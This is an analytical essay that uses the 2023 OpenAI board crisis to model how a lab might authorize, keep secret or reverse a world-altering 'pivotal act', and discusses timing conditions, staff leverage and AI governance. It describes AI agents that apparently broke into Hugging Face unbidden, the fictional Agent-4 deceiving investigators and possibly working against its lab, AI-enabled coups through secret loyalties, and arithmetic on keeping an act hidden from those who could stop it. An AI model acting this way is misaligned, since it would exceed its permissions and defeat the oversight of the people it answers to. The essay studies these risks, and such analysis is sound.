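Almost everything else about carrying out a dismissal has become harder. The directors would have to act through OpenAI Group, under a voting rule that is probably stricter, and unless the matter concerned safety, they would have to consider what the firing would cost stockholders. The Delaware attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance, which might include replacing OpenAI Group's board. If so, giving that notice would be another way for the plan to leak. The directors have also seen what happened to their predecessors, and anyone eager to attempt another dismissal was unlikely to be invited onto the board.

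It is less clear whether a dismissal would be easier to reverse. OpenAI's valuation has risen almost tenfold since the 2023 share sale, so employees who have kept their stakes have far more to lose if the company collapses. They would want the crisis to end quickly, but they would also be more reluctant to leave. A mass move to one new employer looks much less likely than it did in 2023. If the cost of hiring the staff, which Microsoft estimated at $25 billion in 2023, has risen in line with OpenAI's valuation, it would now be about $250 billion. Microsoft would also damage its own investment by hiring them, since a 27% stake would be worth about $230 billion at the spring valuation.

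Employees' threat to resign would be weaker if they scattered among several rivals, because they could not carry on working together. But everyone at OpenAI now knows that a mass threat to resign can work. An employee who once would have waited for 500 colleagues to sign might now sign immediately, because she would expect them to sign too.

A public share listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner, would again change the pressure on its board. Employees could sell their shares on the market, so they would no longer depend on a single planned sale that a board crisis could stop. But the share price would fall within minutes of an unexplained firing, and employees could see how much money they had lost. Stockholders might also have a better case in court than the investors of 2023, because OpenAI Group's directors owe stockholders duties that the charity's directors did not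 owe those investors.

Reversing a CEO's dismissal would probably take longer today than the four days it took in 2023, and a well-prepared board might have a slightly better chance of making the dismissal last than the one in four it would have had then. But the chance that a board would try has probably fallen by much more than any increase in its chance of success.

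## What does this imply for a lab authorizing a world-altering act?

OpenAI's staff, executives and partners undid the firing in about 105 hours. If opponents of a world-altering act needed as long, a lab could finish a three-day act before they stopped it, but probably not a thirty-day act unless it kept most of the work secret. The comparison is rough, because firing someone is very different from using AI to change the world. The 2023 crisis is a better guide to what would happen if a board ordered its own lab to stop.

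### Should a lab plan such an act?

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, for which he wrote much of the AI material, defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". By late 2021, researchers were using the term for events that secure a good outcome for humanity or make one much more likely.

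The definition is deliberately narrow because researchers are tempted to argue that whatever they already work on counts. Curing cancer would not qualify, since somebody could still build a dangerous AI the next day. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but would not qualify either. Preventing anyone from building a hostile superintelligence would qualify, even if it only worked for a time.

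Yudkowsky wants such an act because labs compete. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he argued that building a safe AGI does not make the world safe, because another lab will soon build an unsafe one, so somebody has to use the safe system to stop the others.

Arbital's definition requires the act to succeed, which makes the definition awkward for anyone who has to authorize the act. A board can only vote to attempt something that it hopes will turn out well. If the attempt fails, the same act could be a catastrophe or a crime.

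In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch accepted much of Yudkowsky's reasoning. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that some project will probably build an unsafe version if the world lets them all continue. But he denied that the first lab to succeed should force the others to shut down. He pointed out that a lab will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they can then help bring in regulation.

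Critch also thinks merely planning the act does damage. Rivals may hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder. Inside the lab, people who see themselves as at odds with the world will start to distrust colleagues who don't. Once the lab has a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or defend themselves.

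That pressure is a serious problem for authorization. A lab that spends years recruiting people willing to carry out the act will easily get approval, because most of those who would have objected never joined or have left. In 2023, any one of the four directors could have stopped the firing by refusing to sign. Under the same voting rule, a refusal could be much less likely on a board whose members joined because they believed in a plan.

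Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI labs to be the ones who develop that ability.

One commenter on Critch's essay replied that people who expect to persuade the United Nations, or "humanity", mostly oppose unilateral acts already, while supporters of such acts are pessimistic about persuasion. Telling those supporters that the job belongs to the UN doesn't help if the UN won't do it. Another commenter suspected that most supporters think their own strategy is unlikely to succeed and regulation even less likely to. The main disagreement is probably over how likely persuasion and regulation are to work, which is a question about politics more than AI.

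Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch suggested that many people and institutions could change the world's course through many smaller acts. He admitted this would take more coordination, but thought it might be more feasible and would involve less extreme risks. Yudkowsky wasn't convinced. According to one commenter on the essay, he thought even Critch's example relied on steps that the public and politicians do not currently accept.

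In *Pivotal acts means something specific*, critics argue that a single heroic act seldom resolves a complex situation, and a defender replies that this general rule doesn't settle whether AGI is an exception. The defender is right, but a board that believes it faces an exception should still consider how many others have wrongly believed the same.

More recently, the debate has moved towards governments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that states halt dangerous advances while people keep access to today's safe applications. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), many executives and researchers now think they cannot safely slow down alone, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose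 restraint. This is roughly the process Critch hoped for, but imposing restraint is much harder than asking for it, so the pessimists may still be right.

### Two deadlines

Writers on the 2023 crisis have mostly drawn lessons about companies and workers. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that the nonprofit had proved "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". Rebecca Givan, who studies labor relations at Rutgers University, described the crisis in Bloomberg Law as another case of tech workers learning to act together. Paul Washington of The Conference Board, a business research group, advised boards to communicate with their employees. Toner and McCauley concluded that governments must regulate.

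None of these sources contains the two timing conditions that follow. They are inferred by putting the dates of the crisis into a simple model, and they are only as good as the comparison between a firing and a world-altering act.

Suppose a lab is *L* days ahead of its nearest rival. It takes *D* days to decide on an act and *E* days to carry it out. The *lead condition* is:

*D* + *E* < *L*

If the lab doesn't meet this condition, a rival will have a comparable system before the act is finished.

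The *reversal condition* concerns people who would stop the act if they could. They learn of it *S* days after it begins and need another *R* days to stop it, so the lab needs:

*E* < *S* + *R*

The next example compares a 3-day act with a 30-day act by a lab that has a 90-day lead. It uses the reversal time from the 2023 crisis, about 4.4 days, and three possible decision times: minutes for the signatures, at most 46 days for the directors' talks, or about a year if Sutskever's private doubts count.

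It is harder to say how soon others would notice. OpenAI's board announced the firing at once, so *S* was zero. For the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, *S* was nine days, counted from the first break-in to when OpenAI's investigators connected it to their own agents. Nobody had authorized that attack, but it shows how long an AI operation can go on before people know who is behind it.

| Condition | Assumption | 3-day act | 30-day act |
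|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | The decision takes minutes | Passes with 87 days to spare | Passes with 60 days to spare |
| Lead | The decision takes 46 days | Passes with 41 days to spare | Passes with 14 days to spare |
| Lead | The decision takes a year | Fails | Fails |
| Reversal | Others learn of the act at once | Passes with 1.4 days to spare | Fails by 25.6 days |
| Reversal | Others learn of it after 9 days | Passes, because it is over before they know | Fails by 16.6 days |

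The year is the least suitable of the three decision times because Sutskever spent most of it waiting for a majority. If we exclude that figure, both acts meet the lead condition. The 30-day act still fails the reversal condition unless the lab can keep the act secret for nearly 26 days.

Opponents might be able to stop even the 3-day act. OpenAI's directors were reportedly ready to give in after about a day and a half. If opponents of a world-altering act could force the lab to back down that quickly, and they heard about the act at the start, they could stop it before the 3 days were up.

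A ninety-day lead may also be unrealistically long. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive, puts the leading American lab only two months ahead of its Chinese rival when the lab faces its most important decision. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines two competitors one month behind the leader, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. *Thoughts on AI 2027* objects to the idea of a front-runner three months or more ahead, partly because researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs.

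If the lab has a 60-day lead and the directors talk for 46 days, 14 days remain. The 3-day act still meets the lead condition, but the 30-day act doesn't. If the lead is only 30 days, the rival catches up before the talks end.

The lead condition therefore limits how carefully a board can decide. If the lead is 90 days and the act takes 30, the board has at most 60 days to decide. WilmerHale took about three months to review one dismissal. A board considering a world-altering act would have less time for a much more important question, and might have to rely on evidence from the AI it was thinking of using.

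If the lab deliberated before it had a lead, only the final vote would use up any of the 90 days. But this is the planning Critch warns about. If rivals heard of it and sped up, the lab would lose some of the lead it was trying to save. A board could limit the damage by agreeing on general rules, such as who must approve any use of AI against outsiders, without preparing a particular act.

### How a firing differs

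The directors needed only a few signatures to dismiss Altman, but they also needed hundreds of people to keep working for somebody else. Their decision remained reversible throughout. A world-altering act might instead take weeks to carry out and be impossible to undo afterwards.

Some acts could be reversed, as the firing was. A lab that held its rivals back only for a time would need engineers, suppliers and perhaps a government to keep cooperating throughout, and any of them could end the restriction. This makes a temporary act safer, because people can correct a mistake, but it also gives a lab that is sure it is right a reason to choose something permanent.

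In 2023 the board acted against the chief executive, but a chief executive could also order a world-altering act without asking the board. The directors would then be the ones trying to reverse a decision, and they might hear about it late, as Toner testified they did with ChatGPT. At OpenAI, the charity's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but a chief executive might argue that using an unreleased model does not count as a release.

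The directors could still fire him. But if they took 46 days to agree, as they may have in 2023, even the 30-day act would be over before they voted. They would presumably move faster in an emergency, but they would then have less time to check what they had heard.

The staff's reaction would be hard to predict. In 2023, employees with very different motives could all support Altman's return, but a world-altering act would probably divide them. Some would see it as the reason they had joined, while others would think of friends at the labs it was meant to stop, or of going to prison. A safety measure might not provoke the staff at all, and none of the pauses in 2026 led to a revolt.

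The employees' main leverage in 2023, a credible threat to leave, might not work either, because an act that shut down other AI projects would close many of the places where they could go. But one whistleblower might have more power over a secret act than hundreds of employees threatening to resign, because exposing it doesn't require a new employer or the support of 700 colleagues. In *AI 2027*, a single whistleblower tells the New York Times that the leading lab's AI may be out of control, and the government steps in.

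A computing supplier would also be in a stronger position than Microsoft was in 2023, when cutting off OpenAI's chips would have worked too slowly to matter. An act that ran on a supplier's servers would need them continuously, and the supplier could switch them off within minutes if it knew what was happening. A lab with its own data centers would not have this weakness.

Governments had little part in the 2023 crisis, but they could hardly ignore a world-altering act. Unlike investors, they could seize equipment or arrest people. They could also take the lab's side if the act seemed likely to help their country. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that a government might struggle to control a lab. In their scenario, the White House considers replacing the lab's chief executive but backs off after "intense employee protests". Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, though the passage doesn't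 mention Altman.

### When AI does more of the work

The power employees had in 2023 may not last. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind that estimate, and people still supervised the work. The share of code Claude writes is also a poor guide to how much the company still needs its engineers, because someone who decides what to build may write none of the code.

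OpenAI's claim is more modest. Its *Research acceleration*, also from September, announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully still needed human intervention. If these figures are roughly right, a mass resignation would still have crippled either company in the autumn of 2026.

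Staff could keep some of this power for longer than the figures suggest. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a lab in June 2027 that runs 250,000 copies of a coding AI. Most of its human researchers can no longer contribute usefully, yet removing them all would still slow research by half.

That would be a large loss, but it would happen slowly. If the lab had been progressing as fast as its nearest rival, working at half speed would use up a 90-day lead in about 180 days. In 2023, the directors faced losing most of the staff within days. A chief executive would find it much easier to ignore a threat that took six months to take full effect.

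Staff could lose their power over a particular act even sooner. They can stop it by refusing to work only if the lab needs them for it. A lab might depend on its researchers for next year's model but not for an operation that its AI agents could carry out next week. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without any employee asking them to.

Automation would also make an act easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about the 30-day act has a 0.1% chance per day of telling someone who would try to stop it. This number is invented, and real people would be more likely to talk about a plan that horrified them. The lab has to keep the secret for 25.6 days, so if *n* people know, the chance of keeping it is 0.999 to the power of 25.6 × *n*.

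| People who know | Chance that the secret lasts long enough |
|---|---|
| 5 | 88% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 250 | 0.2% |

The last row is the size of the inner group in *AI 2027*, which has 200 researchers and 50 government officials. If AI reduced the number of people involved from 50 to 5, nobody would need to persuade the other 45, and an act that would probably have leaked in time would probably stay secret.

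Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a similar danger for whole countries. People seizing power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI could do the work of those who might refuse. A leader could make AI workers loyal to himself, somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a small group could keep the most powerful capabilities for itself. A lab that carried out a world-altering act would not necessarily be staging a coup, but it would also avoid having to persuade people.

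The paper's remedies include training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties and giving several groups access to the strongest capabilities. A lab could similarly train its AI to refuse any act that lacked the required approvals. This would replace part of the check that employees now provide, as long as the person who wanted the act could not secretly change the training.

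### A vote of six to four

*AI 2027* describes unusually concretely how people might vote on such questions. After a whistleblower's leak, the government amends its contract with the leading lab, the fictional OpenBrain, to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee must decide what to do about Agent-4, an AI that may be secretly working against the lab.

The worried researchers want OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that continuing to trust Agent-4 carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and the Chinese rival is two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed. In the more hopeful of the two endings, the committee votes 6–4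 to slow down.

This process is much better than the one OpenAI's directors followed, because both sides make their case before the vote and the committee keeps investigating afterwards. The committee first restricts communication between copies of Agent-4, and the lab brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. The lab shuts the system down only after that.

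But the slowdown uses up OpenBrain's lead. By December its AI is about as capable as its rival's, though OpenBrain has far more computing power. It has more because the President used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

Shutting down five competitors is close to the kind of act that Critch didn't want a lab to plan. But in *AI 2027* an elected president does it under an existing law, after bargaining with the companies' leaders, and a court or a later government could undo much of it. These differences answer some of Critch's objections, though they hardly make the outcome safe.

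A few members of the committee then think about seizing power for themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine them justifying it by saying, "We have to act before he does." The members fear each other much as labs fear their rivals, and a member who expects a colleague to seize power next week has a reason not to deliberate until then.

To prevent one member from taking over, the committee requires the full membership to approve changes to the rules governing the AI's behaviour, and lets every member read everyone's conversations with the AI. The AI still answers to the committee, which gives its members "power over the fate of humanity". A good voting procedure can stop one member from taking over and still leave everyone outside the committee without a say.

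The different voting thresholds are worth copying, though. A simple majority can order the slowdown, but changing the AI's rules apparently takes everyone's consent. A lab could require unanimity for a world-altering act and let a small minority order a pause. This would make a justified act harder to approve, and a board that feared missing its chance might resent the rule. But it would make it harder for the most confident members, who may not be the best informed, to push an act through.

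The scenario's authors stress that it is a prediction, not a recommendation. Its fictional vote is also no evidence of how a real committee would behave. When they made recommendations in July 2026, they preferred a deal between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown", so that companies in several countries develop superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

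### Would a quick reversal be good news?

The 2023 crisis should, in one respect, reassure anyone who shares Critch's fear of a rash team with a powerful system. Four people made a momentous decision that they had barely checked, and others quickly undid it. If a few people at a lab tried something far more dangerous that needed the staff's help, the staff could probably stop them too.

The staff and Microsoft could also have stopped a decision that was right. The board had never properly explained the firing to them. They were reacting to how it affected OpenAI and themselves, so they might well have opposed it even if every accusation in the memo had been proven.

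Labs might propose ten world-altering acts, of which nine are reckless and one would prevent a catastrophe. If staff block 90% of proposals regardless of merit, on average 0.9 reckless acts and 0.1 good ones go ahead. The staff have prevented a lot of harm, but the acts that get through are still nine times as likely to be reckless as good. Critch would probably accept that tradeoff. Yudkowsky's 2022 argument implies that it is much worse, because everyone may die if nobody carries out the one good act.

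The lesson of 2023 is more discouraging for a justified stop, because a stop works much like a firing. A board can order one in minutes, but everybody soon knows about it, and it lasts only while the staff and the chief executive go along with it. If a lab had to pause for 90 days to fix a dangerous model, opponents of the pause would have 90 days to organize, and opponents of the 2023 firing needed fewer than five. The pauses of 2026 lasted up to about six weeks, but the companies' leaders seem to have supported them.

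So employees and partners have the most power over a board that tells its lab to stop, and the least over a chief executive whose AI can finish something quickly and in secret. The reverse would be safer. A lab could correct part of this by requiring several people outside the chief executive's control to approve any use of AI against outsiders. It is harder for one company to make a stop last, because its staff can leave for a rival that is still working. If governments stopped all the labs at once, staff could no longer get around the stop by moving to a rival.
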